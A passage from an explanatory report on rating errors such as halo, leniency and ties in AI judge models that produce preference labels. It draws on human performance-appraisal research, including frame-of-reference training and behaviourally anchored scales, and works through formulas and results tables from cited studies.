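- b is the spread. At 1, the judge spreads its scores as widely as it should, and a smaller b squeezes them together.
- s raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it represents leniency or severity.

If the same judge scores responses A and B, the difference between their scores is

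b × [(1 − h) × (q of A − q of B) + h × (g of A − g of B)]

The s cancels because a judge that is one point too lenient raises both responses' scores by one point. It also cancels for a judge that is lenient on some tasks and severe on others, since both responses answer the same prompt. The spread b multiplies the difference, so it changes the size of the gap but not which response is ahead. Halo can reverse the order, but only if the overall impression favours the worse response.

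Suppose A is confident and well formatted but has some errors, so its true quality is 3.0 and the judge's impression of it is 4.5. B is plainer and better, with a true quality of 3.5 and an impression of 3.0. With s = 0 and b = 1, the scores are:

| Weight of halo (h) | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.50 | B |
| .10 | 3.15 | 3.45 | B |
| .25 | 3.375 | 3.375 | Tie |
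| .40 | 3.60 | 3.30 | A |

B is better by 0.5 points, but A makes a better impression by 1.5 points, so the label is wrong once h exceeds 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25.

Averaging scores for several aspects reduces independent errors but not halo error. If a judge makes an independent error of about 0.8 points on each of four aspects, the typical error in the average is only 0.4. But a general impression moves all four scores in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove its effect.

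Developers sometimes want a label for each aspect, for example to train one model to recognise truthful responses and another to recognise helpful ones. Halo distorts these labels even when the overall label is right. Suppose A scores 2 for truthfulness and 4 for helpfulness, while B scores 4 and 3. The true averages are still 3.0 and 3.5. This time the judge's impression correctly favours B, by 4.5 to 3.0, so the overall label is right whatever the weight of halo. But A's one-point lead in helpfulness shrinks to half a point at h = .20, and the helpfulness label wrongly favours B once h exceeds .40.

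### When severity and spread matter

Severity cancels out only if it is the same for both responses. Suppose a developer scores A, switches to a judge that is 0.6 points harsher, and then scores B. Without halo, A gets 3.0 and B gets 2.9 instead of the 3.5 it would have got from the first judge, so the label wrongly favours A. A shift of 0.6 points is 15% of the range of a five-point scale, close to the largest shift between model versions in Sunkavalli's audit (13%). The same error can occur when two people of different severity each score one of the responses. Cui and colleagues' pipeline avoids the problem because GPT-4 scores all four responses together.

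Anchoring can affect labels in the same way. The effect of an earlier number cancels out if it shifts both scores equally, but not if the number appears in the prompt for only one response. This could happen when a developer compares a first draft with a revision and includes the first draft's score in the revision's prompt.

A small spread can cause ties when the judge has to give whole numbers. With b = 0.4, s = 2 and no halo, A's score before rounding is 3.2 and B's is 3.4, so both get a 3. The developer must then drop the pair or break the tie some other way. Leniency can also cause ties, because scores can't go above the top of the scale. If s = 1.6 and b = 1, A's score is 4.6 and B's would be 5.1, so both get a 5.

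Some pipelines also use the size of the gap between scores. Shen and colleagues took the best and worst UltraFeedback responses to each prompt and kept the pair only if their overall scores differed by at least 1.5 points. If a judge halved the differences between scores, this rule would discard every pair whose true difference is less than 3 points.

Cui and colleagues used the gap to train a reward model, which learns from preference labels to score new responses and can then guide another model's training. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

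−log σ(reward of chosen response − reward of rejected response − m)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and m is the gap between the judge's two scores, rescaled to be at most 1. A larger m pushes the reward model to separate the two responses further. Halo can therefore affect training even when it doesn't change the label. In the first example, a halo weight of .10 leaves the label correct but reduces the gap from 0.50 to 0.30.

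When a judge chooses directly between two responses, severity and spread no longer affect the label because the judge gives no scores. Halo remains, since the judge can still choose the response that makes the better impression, and the order of the responses can become a new source of error. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, an older reward model that reads both responses and picks one. On one set of human preferences, it was right 72.0% of the time when the better response came first and 38.8% when it came second.

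### How often scores tie

The crowding of scores near the top of the scale in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* also produced many ties. The table shows how often the overall scores from three of the twelve judges agreed with the existing labels for 5,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 data. (The tie and reversal figures come from subtracting the paper's percentages.)

| Judge and scale | Chosen response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
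|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1 to 5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1 to 10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

On the five-point scale, every judge gave both responses the same score in at least 42% of the pairs. The ten-point scale reduced these ties for all twelve judges, but it also increased the share of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. The wider scale added more right answers than wrong ones for Llama, but about as many of each for InternLM2.5, which is no better than breaking the ties at random.

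The gaps between scores were also small. On the ten-point scale, chosen responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained as a judge, gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. When the researchers repeated each rating ten times with some randomness, the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. If two responses are less than a point apart, this variation alone can decide the label.

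These figures probably overstate the problem for pipelines that average four aspects. An average of four whole-number scores from 1 to 5 can take 17 values instead of five, so ties should be rarer. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that Qwen3 235B tied 14.7% of 60,829 pairs when it scored the usual four aspects separately. Strong halo would remove much of this advantage, because a response with the same score on every aspect has a whole-number average.

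Developers can also require a judge to choose between two responses it has scored equally, as with a judge prompt in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that calls for a ranking in addition to individual scores.

### Using the model's internal information

*Reference-Free Rating* tests three replacements for the stated score, two of them similar to methods that Feldhus and colleagues tried. The simplest is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge assigns one response a probability of .70 for a 4 and .30 for a 5, and another response .95 and .05. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.30 and 4.05, so the two responses are no longer tied.

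A second method is to ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The third is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activity just before it answers.

The table gives each method's average accuracy on ten sets of labelled pairs. The researchers broke ties between stated scores at random.

| Judge | Stated score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
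|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | .78 | .82 | .74 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .76 | .80 | .75 | Not tested |
| Phi-4 | .74 | .80 | .76 | .80 |
| Qwen3 14B | .74 | .64 | .78 | .78 |

Probability weighting helped three of these judges but made Qwen3 14B considerably worse. It failed completely for Prometheus, another specialised judge, which didn't follow the new prompt. A probe raised Prometheus's accuracy from .66 to .73, but training one requires labelled pairs. Probability weighting brought little or no gain in predicting the scores of single responses.

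Melikidze and colleagues chose probability-weighted scores for their own pipeline, but their evidence for that choice is mixed. On one test, the change eliminated ties and raised the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher from 75.4% to 76.7%. By subtraction, the share in which it scored lower must have risen from about 10% to 23%. Breaking the original ties at random would have put the preferred response ahead in about 83% of pairs. The weighted scores did better on two other tests. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from .698 to .744, and agreement with people on another set of comparisons rose from 60.4% to 62.7%.

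The method also works poorly when the judge reasons before scoring. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 235B put nearly all its probability on one score for every aspect of both responses in 88% of pairs. The weighted average was then just the stated score, and 11.3% of all pairs tied. This is a problem for developers who ask judges to explain their scores first, as Cui and colleagues did.

These methods mainly address a small b in the formula combined with rounding. They don't remove halo. If a judge overrates a response for its confident tone, the judge's probabilities will probably reflect that error too.

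### Human preference labels

Two widely used open datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, rely on human raters, while UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data rely mostly on models (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*). Human labels aren't necessarily more consistent than model labels. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The students agreed with one another on 55% to 58% of the pairs and with GPT-4 on 59% to 61%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

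Human labels can also reflect general impressions. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), online workers checked responses from several models of that period for ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated the responses' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on overall ratings only weakly rewards accuracy.

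As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers marked these responses down for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a response less true. The researchers suspect that the workers' first impressions influenced these ratings, which would be a halo error.

The researchers then instructed the models to answer either cautiously or with authority. They hid these instructions from the workers and carefully checked 300 responses for each kind of error themselves. The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the response was assertive. The workers thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to contain mistakes.

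In the formula, assertive wording raises g without raising q. It could therefore flip a label in favour of a response with more errors, although the study measured ratings and error reports, not labels for pairs. The researchers used their own checks as the standard and acknowledge that these may not be entirely unbiased.

### Effects on the trained model

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on labels with and without a known amount of halo, so the effect of rater errors on the finished model remains uncertain. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed the judge or the choice of pairs.

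*Tulu 3* used five judge models to label the same 10,000 prompts and responses, then trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average benchmark scores were close, ranging from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. This is what we would expect if the judges differed mainly in severity, which cancels out when a judge's scores for two responses are compared. But the experiment can't detect an error that all five judges share, because every trained model would inherit it. The 0.7-point difference also isn't negligible, since the best form of preference training in the paper's tuning experiments added only 1.6 points in total.

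Cui and colleagues compared reward models trained on averaged aspect scores with ones trained on a single overall score from GPT-4. The models trained on aspect scores did slightly better on average (71.0% accuracy against 69.9%) and clearly better on one of the four test sets (65.2% against 62.0%). If halo had made the aspect scores copies of an overall impression, training on them should have given no advantage. However, GPT-4 scored the aspects of all four responses together but gave overall scores one response at a time, which could also explain the difference.

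Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts and judge fixed and varied which responses they paired. They had 30 models respond to each prompt, then trained one model directly on the resulting labels and a separate reward model on the same data. The table shows how much each model improved on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Responses in each pair | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Gain, trained model | Gain, reward model |
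|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | .111 | .318 |
| Two with a large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | .120 | .339 |
| Two at random | 4.52 | 3.56 | .046 | .278 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4.75 | 3.81 | .036 | .287 |
| Two predicted to be strong (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | .023 | .224 |
| A large and a small Qwen3 model's | 4.55 | 2.92 | .137 | .100 |

Pairs with large score gaps mostly gave better results than pairs of two strong responses. One reason may be that halo, rounding and random variation seldom reverse a gap of two or three points but can easily reverse one of 0.3. But a model could also learn more from a large contrast even if every label were correct, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

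The last row used no judge, because the researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better. That assumption must sometimes be wrong, yet the resulting labels produced the best trained model and the worst reward model. Much of the trained model's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares responses. A judge that favours confident or well-formatted text could reward the trained model for writing that way even if it learned to do so from faulty labels, so improvement on such a benchmark doesn't show that the labels were right.

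A rater's higher benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that its labels will train a better model. Melikidze and colleagues tried a reward model that scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2, but training on its labels made the resulting models significantly worse.

Some evidence suggests that errors in human labels carry over to models trained on them. Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness correlated at .68 with rated quality, and that Llama 2 13B was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Both models learned from human preferences, but only Llama 2 did so through reinforcement learning on its own responses. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in size, data and developer.

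Recent models often use "rather than" to dismiss an alternative that nobody proposed, and Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for this habit. They found that raters and open reward models favoured responses containing the phrase. They conjecture that preference training spreads it because each label covers a single response, where the phrase can make a claim look careful, and so can't reflect how tiresome the phrase becomes over a long text.

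## Frame-of-reference training and scored examples

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard by having them rate practice cases, compare their ratings with expert scores and discuss the differences. A judge model given the same training might get better at telling good responses from bad ones, or it might only learn to score higher or lower overall. An overall shift would do little to improve preference labels, because it cancels out when the same judge scores both responses.

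### How people learn the standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed the method in 1981 for raters whose standards differed from their organisation's. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, describes their procedure:

1. The raters read a job description and discuss what someone needs in order to do the job well.
2. They read three short accounts of people at work, one outstanding, one average and one unsatisfactory.
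3. They rate each person on scales that describe behaviour, and justify every rating.
4. The trainer gives the correct ratings, which come from earlier ratings by workers and supervisors, and explains the reasons for them.
5. The group discusses where its ratings differed from the correct ones.

Later versions spend more time defining the dimensions and describing good, average and poor behaviour for each. In *Frame of Reference Training to Improve Learner Assessment*, Dambro (2026) suggests that a version for medical teachers start by asking what excellence looks like in a skill such as taking a patient's history. The teachers write down the behaviours they would expect, compare their list with a published rubric, and then rate videos or role-plays of varying quality. They also learn to replace impressions such as "disinterested" with observations such as poor eye contact.

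### Warning raters about errors

The older method, rater error training, explains halo and leniency to raters and tells them to avoid both. It changes the ratings, but when Bernardin and Pence tested it in 1980, the trained raters were less accurate than untrained ones. According to Stamoulis, their explanation was that the raters had learned to give lower and more varied scores regardless of the performance they saw. If an employee is good at everything, a rater who spreads the scores out to avoid halo will get some of them wrong.

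Other experiments, including the one in Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), found neither a loss nor a gain in accuracy. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. The accuracy training was close to frame-of-reference training, since it taught raters what each dimension meant and which behaviours to look for. It made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not reduce leniency or improve accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training, so error training seems to have undone some of the benefit.

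Developers sometimes give judge models similar warnings. Feuer and colleagues instructed their judges not to mix the criteria, but scores for different criteria still rose and fell together. Habibullah and colleagues found that telling models to grade harshly changes their marks, but such a general instruction doesn't explain the difference between a 3 and a 4.

### What the training improves

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled the early studies of four kinds of training, including these two. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though some measures of accuracy improved more than others. One of the two that improved most was Borman's measure, which correlates a rater's scores on each dimension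 with the expert scores.

A constant difference in level doesn't affect a correlation, so people seem to learn more from the training than just to score higher or lower. Stamoulis's own experiment supports this. The training improved three of Cronbach's four components of accuracy: which people are better overall, which dimensions score higher overall, and each person's particular strengths and weaknesses. Stamoulis does not list an improvement in the fourth component, the general level of the scores.

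More accurate ratings can also show more halo. Stamoulis reports that Hedge and Kavanagh found in 1988 that frame-of-reference training slightly increased both accuracy and halo. An employer who judged the training by a halo index would have concluded that it had failed.

Researchers disagree about which part of the procedure makes ratings more accurate. Bernardin and Pence also tried a 45-minute session in which raters discussed the dimensions and examples of good and bad work, but did not practise. These raters were more accurate than those given error training, but no more accurate than those given no training. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, similarly found that teaching the standard made raters agree more with one another without making them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Repeated practice ratings did raise accuracy, and feedback on them raised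 it further. Athey and McIntyre (1987), however, credited the gains in their study to the standards and examples of behaviour. Some early experiments can't settle the question, because only the frame-of-reference group got practice and feedback, or because its session was twice as long.

Why the training works is also less clear than its designers thought. If it works by correcting unusual standards, raters who already share the organisation's standard should gain little from it. Stamoulis tested this and did not find that raters with unusual standards improved more in accuracy than the others.

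Results also vary between settings. In a study for a US Air Force laboratory, Dickinson found that frame-of-reference training produced more accurate performance ratings than the other methods tested. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, however, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. Maniar found that the training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. Dambro describes the evidence on rater training in medical education as mixed.

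### The same steps for a judge model

No published study seems to have taken a judge model through the whole procedure, so the evidence comes from tests of its parts.

| Step for people | Counterpart for a judge model | Tested on judge models? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the dimensions | Put definitions in the prompt | Yes |
| Show what earns each score | Put scored examples in the prompt | Yes |
| Rate practice cases | Have the judge score examples before it sees the expert scores | Apparently not |
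| Compare with expert scores | Add expert scores to the prompt, or fine-tune the judge on them | Yes, but without practice ratings |
| Discuss the differences | Give the judge the reasons for the correct scores | In part, with another model's reasons |

Practice is the hardest step to reproduce with a judge model. People carry what they learn from one practice case to the next, but a judge model keeps nothing between calls unless the developer puts it in the prompt or changes the model's weights. Putting the judge's own mistaken practice scores in the prompt could also make its later scores worse, because earlier scores can pull later ones toward them.

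Earlier studies had mixed results with scored examples. The examples made GPT-5 more accurate on Zhang and colleagues' clock drawings, but GPT-4 was still far too lenient on one of Yang and colleagues' two tasks.

### Adding one scored example

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested the effect of a single example on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. Each question has four responses, one of them right. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, scored each response from 1 to 10 in a separate call. A question counted as correct only if the right response scored higher than each of the other three, so a tie for first place counted as wrong.

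For each question, the researchers drew another question at random, had GPT-5.4 score a response to it, and added the scored response to the judge's prompt as an example. They tried using a good response, a poor one, one of each, or a response from a different category of question, such as a maths answer in a prompt about safety. They also tried replacing the example with a one-sentence criterion. The maths criterion was to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate.

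| Added to the prompt | Accuracy, one score per response | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good example | 72.4% | 81.3–81.7% |
| Poor example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | Up by roughly 1 to 2 points | 81.3–81.7% |
| Example from another category | 72.4% | 81.3–81.7% |
| One-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The gains from examples are small. The judge got about 37 more questions right with the poor example and about 12 more with the good one. Lail and Markham suggest that a judge may find it easier to distinguish a response from a bad example than to match it to a good one, but a difference of 25 questions is weak evidence for this. The example from another category helped as much as a good one from the same category, so the judge probably learned little about what makes a good maths answer or a safe refusal.

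All four responses to a question were scored with the same kind of example, so a general shift in the scores wouldn't have changed which one came first. The gain might come from fewer ties. Without an example, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie. Averaging eight scores cut ties to 4.5%, and the examples then made almost no difference. The one-sentence criterion still added 2.1 points, so it seems to have improved the judgements themselves. With one score per response, most of the criterion's benefit came from maths and safety questions, where accuracy rose by 12 and 3.3 points.

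The criterion is also cheaper than an example because it adds only a few words to each prompt. An example requires a fifth scoring call in addition to the usual four, whose prompts must all include it. Using both a good and a poor example requires two extra calls and still longer prompts. Averaging eight scores cost about five times as much as the standard method. Lail and Markham also combined the criterion, the poor example and eight scores each from GPT-5.4 and a smaller model. This combination cost 6.8 times as much as the standard method and reached 82.6% accuracy, lower than with the criterion and eight scores alone.

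This was a weak version of frame-of-reference training, because the example's score came from GPT-5.4 itself. In the human procedure, feedback comes from someone who knows the right answer. Giving a judge only its own earlier score may make it more consistent, but can't correct a wrong standard.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can also correct a judge's scores without changing the judge. In the audit of essay marking, Sunkavalli used some of the human-scored Brazilian essays to estimate each judge's average error, subtracted that error from the judge's other scores, and checked the result on 400 held-out essays.

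The judges' typical error on the 1,000-point scale fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten essays do nearly as well as 100 because independent errors add as squares. With ten essays, the estimate of a judge's average error is typically off by about 160/√10, or 50 points, which raises the typical error only from 160 to √(160² + 50²), or about 168.

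The remaining 160 points come from disagreement about individual essays, which subtracting an average can't correct. This is a large error, since giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores.

The judges' correlations with the human scores, .47 to .56, limit how much any straight-line correction can achieve. If a judge's scores correlate at r with the human ones, the smallest typical error is

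180 × √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of .52, the error comes to 154 points, the same as Sunkavalli got by correcting both the level and the spread of the scores. More human-scored essays would hardly lower it. Some of the error also comes from the human scores.

A more elaborate correction, which matched scores by rank, did worse. An essay in a judge's top tenth received a mark from the humans' top tenth, and the typical error was 178. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the correction followed chance features of the 100 essays too closely. But much of the error would probably remain with any number of essays. Matching by rank gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human ones. With equal spreads and a correlation of .52, the formula for differential elevation that Cronbach applied to the teacher's IQ estimates predicts an error of about 176.

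Correcting the level of a judge's scores matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. This reduced wrong decisions from 57% to 26% of essays, which is still too high for Sunkavalli to recommend any of the judges for unsupervised pass-or-fail decisions.

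Each version of the judge also needs its own correction. Correcting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately reduced the 133-point gap between them to almost nothing on average, though the two versions could still differ by up to about 13 points in any one school. A school can detect such a change by having both versions mark the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit, but the smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100.

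For preference labels, subtracting a judge's average error helps only when different judges or versions score the two responses.

### Fine-tuning on other raters' scores

Fine-tuning builds the standard into the judge, so the prompt no longer has to supply it. Many developers fine-tune on scores from a stronger model because those scores are cheap. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge called Themis, which was trained on GPT-4's evaluations of chatbot responses, with 10,000 ratings of single responses and 5,000 comparisons. GPT-4 listed each response's strengths and shortcomings, so Themis learned from reasons as well as scores, much as human raters do in the last steps of frame-of-reference training.

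Themis agreed with human preferences about as well as GPT-4 did on familiar kinds of task and slightly less well on others, though it was less than a hundredth of GPT-4's size. But adding more of GPT-4's evaluations didn't reliably improve it, which Hu and colleagues attribute to flaws in model-generated data. A judge trained on GPT-4's evaluations also learns its leniency and halo errors, since nothing in the training marks them as mistakes.

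Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used human scores in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Their judges rated answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The researchers compared three open models before and after training, testing them on 405 answers to questions that were not in the training data. One model, Sarvam-M, also had two versions that combined training with examples.

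| Judge | Spread of scores (human spread = 1) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, untrained | 0.32 | .081 |
| Three models, examples in the prompt | 0.62 | .122 |
| Three models, fine-tuned | 1.07 | .129 |
| Three models, fine-tuned and then trained on preferences | 1.08 | .132 |
| Sarvam-M, trained with examples in its prompts | 0.65 | .177 |
| Sarvam-M, trained, then given human-scored examples | 0.63 | .184 |

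Fine-tuning corrected the narrow range of the scores but hardly improved their agreement with human scores. To see how this can happen, suppose people score four answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 3, 2, 3 and 4. Doubling each score's distance from the average changes the judge's scores to 3, 1, 3 and 5. Their spread is now close to that of the human scores, but the correlation between the two is still .67, and the judge, unlike the people, still scores the first answer above the second.

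Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much of the change in each model's scores was stretching of this kind. It made up 17% to 30% of the change in Sarvam-M and Gemma 3. Movement toward the human scores made up at most 3.5% of the change in any model, and most of the rest had no clear direction. A random change to 1,620 scores (four for each of the 405 answers) would on average put less than 0.1% in any particular direction, so 3.5% is more than chance would produce. Still, the gains in correlation were small, and on completeness the correlation fell from .134 to .079.

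The two versions that combined training with examples had the highest correlations and were the only ones to improve on all four criteria. This test is the closest of these to the human procedure, but it involved only one model. The researchers also picked the best-correlating version of each model at every stage, which favours stages with more versions.

All the correlations are low, perhaps partly because of the human scores. Fifteen people supplied them, but the data don't show who gave which score, so it's impossible to tell how well any two of them would have agreed.

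Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether correcting the scores afterwards could replace the examples. They used human-scored answers to fit a straight-line correction for a judge that had been through both kinds of training. With fewer than about 40 answers, they couldn't be confident that the corrected scores correlated with the human ones. With more, the correlation levelled off below the .184 that Sarvam-M reached with examples in its prompt.

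This result does not necessarily conflict with the audit, where ten essays were enough for most of the benefit, because the two studies measured different things. The audit measured the size of the errors, which falls when a correction removes a judge's severity. Mukherjee and colleagues measured correlation. A linear correction can't raise correlation for a single criterion unless it reverses the order of the scores. Otherwise, it can raise correlation only when researchers pool several criteria and correct them differently.

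### Corrections that can change the order

More flexible corrections can change which response comes out ahead. A method called LLM-Rubric trains a small neural network to predict each human judge's scores from a language model's answers to several questions about a text. The network can learn to weight the answers differently for a judge who cares mostly about accuracy than for one who cares mostly about tone. If the language model overrates confident responses but one of its answers still reflects their errors, the network could learn to give that answer more weight.

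But no correction can recover information that the judge's answers don't contain. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the weighted combination of all their judges' scores that best predicted the human scores, then tested it on items they hadn't used to find the weights. On the medical questions, the combination explained essentially none of the variation in the human scores.

It did better on a second set of questions, written in eight Indian languages and covering health, finance and everyday life, where three people had rated every answer. It left unexplained about 80% of the variation in their ratings of how natural the language was and whether the answer contained invented information, and 55% for whether the answer met the requirements of the task. Part of the unexplained variation is disagreement among the raters, which no judge could predict.

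The judges also shared some of their errors on these questions, so averaging more judges can't remove all of the error. On the language and invention criteria, judges agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, with correlations of about .35, but judges' correlations with people were only .21 and .24. On the task requirements, which someone can check, the correlation between judges and people was .42, not far below the .47 between two people.

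## Behavioural anchors and detailed rubrics

A behavioural anchor is a concrete description, on the rating form, of what earns a given score. It gives supervisors a shared standard and is cheaper than training each of them. Developers of judge models similarly write rubrics that describe each score, reasonably assuming that fuller descriptions will produce better scores.

### How Smith and Kendall built a scale

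Smith and Kendall introduced behaviourally anchored scales in *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), for rating nurses. Head nurses supplied most of the content, in five steps:

1. They listed the qualities that matter in the job and defined each one.
2. They wrote down incidents, meaning short examples of good, average and poor behaviour, for each quality.
3. Other nurses received the incidents without labels and sorted them back into the qualities. Smith and Kendall called this retranslation, after the way translators check a text by having someone translate it back. They dropped any incident that did not reliably return to its original quality.
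4. Judges scored how good or bad each remaining incident was.
5. Smith and Kendall kept the incidents on which the judges agreed closely and placed each one on the scale at its average score.

The last two steps matter because an incident can have a sensible average and still be useless as an anchor. Suppose eight experts place two incidents on a five-point scale for the truthfulness of responses about visas. They score "quotes last year's fee" 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, and "gives no source for a correct claim" 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 and 3. Both average 3, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.5. The first incident can mark a 3 on the scale, but the second can't because the experts disagree about its score.

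An invented scale built this way might look like the right-hand column below.

| Score | Bare scale | Anchored scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely truthful | Every fee, form and deadline is correct |
| 4 | | The steps are correct, but a detail nobody would act on is wrong, such as the year the visa was introduced |
| 3 | | Quotes last year's fee, which the user will notice when paying |
| 2 | | Gives a deadline that is a month too late |
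| 1 | Not truthful at all | Tells the user to submit a form that doesn't exist |

With the bare scale, two judges can agree on everything wrong with a response and still give it a 2 and a 4. The anchored scale is hard to use in a different way, because most responses won't contain any of the mistakes used as anchors, and the rater has to decide what is about as bad as a wrong deadline. *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) cites research showing that people often don't realise they should make this comparison and treat the anchors as things they must actually have seen.

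Most rubric prompts skip nearly all of Smith and Kendall's procedure. A developer, or another language model, writes a description for each score and puts it straight into the prompt. Nobody collects incidents from real responses, checks that other raters would sort each description under the intended dimension, or removes descriptions when raters disagree about what score they represent.

Rubrics often describe degrees of quality instead of behaviour. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, includes a widely used rubric for school essays. An essay that scores 6 shows "clear and consistent mastery", a 5 "reasonably consistent mastery" and a 4 "adequate mastery". These phrases hardly help a judge choose between a 4 and a 5. Each description also covers argument, organisation, vocabulary and grammar together, so a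 brilliant essay full of spelling mistakes fits two or three levels. Retranslation, in which raters sort the shuffled descriptions back into levels, would have exposed this problem. It would take little effort to try with several judge models as the raters.

### Rating formats among people

The careful procedure produced disappointing results. In 1980, Landy and Farr published a review of research on performance rating. Landy later recalled that they considered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* reports that they found no unequivocal evidence favouring any one format. They called for a moratorium on format research and for more work on how raters think.

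Borman and Vallon (1974), in *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, had pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rate nurses on Smith and Kendall's anchored scales and on a simpler numerical scale. Supervisors agreed slightly more and felt more confident in their ratings when they used the anchored scales. But the simpler scale produced less leniency and distinguished better between nurses. Borman and Vallon suggested that the anchored scales did worse on these two measures because these supervisors had not helped to write them, or because some anchors didn't suit the new hospitals. A judge model also always uses a scale that somebody else wrote, often for other texts.

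Borman later compared five formats in the 1979 experiment on training. The format affected both halo and accuracy, but which format was most accurate depended on the job. The wording of scale labels can also cause leniency. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters of rating measures* reports that commonly used labels are more negative than people believe, which pushes ratings toward the top of the scale.

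Hoffman and colleagues think the field gave up on formats too early. Much of the research had judged formats by how much halo and leniency they produced, which is weak evidence of accuracy. Some of the studies that measured accuracy had favourable results. Hoffman and colleagues tested a simpler kind of anchoring, in which the form defines each dimension and gives examples of effective and ineffective behaviour, without tying an example to every score.

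In a laboratory study, 151 students rated managers in two videotaped meetings. Students whose form included behavioural examples were more accurate than those whose form had only the definitions and a checklist, and about as accurate as those who had received frame-of-reference training. This is good evidence that examples can help human raters, though a trainer also read the examples aloud.

Their field study is less convincing. Colleagues rated 131 managers on an ordinary form and, in later years, 190 other managers on the new one. The apparent large reduction in halo depends on averaging the correlations between dimensions without their minus signs. Calculated that way, the average fell from .58 to .40, but ten of the 21 correlations on the old form were negative, and with the signs included the average rose from .28 to .36. The highest correlations did fall, from a maximum of .99 to .76,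 but the managers and parts of the form had changed as well.

### Trait names or full descriptions

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (April 2026) tested whether full descriptions help models used as judges, using nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 contains American school essays with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, scored from 1 to 5 on six traits in ELLIPSE and three in DREsS.

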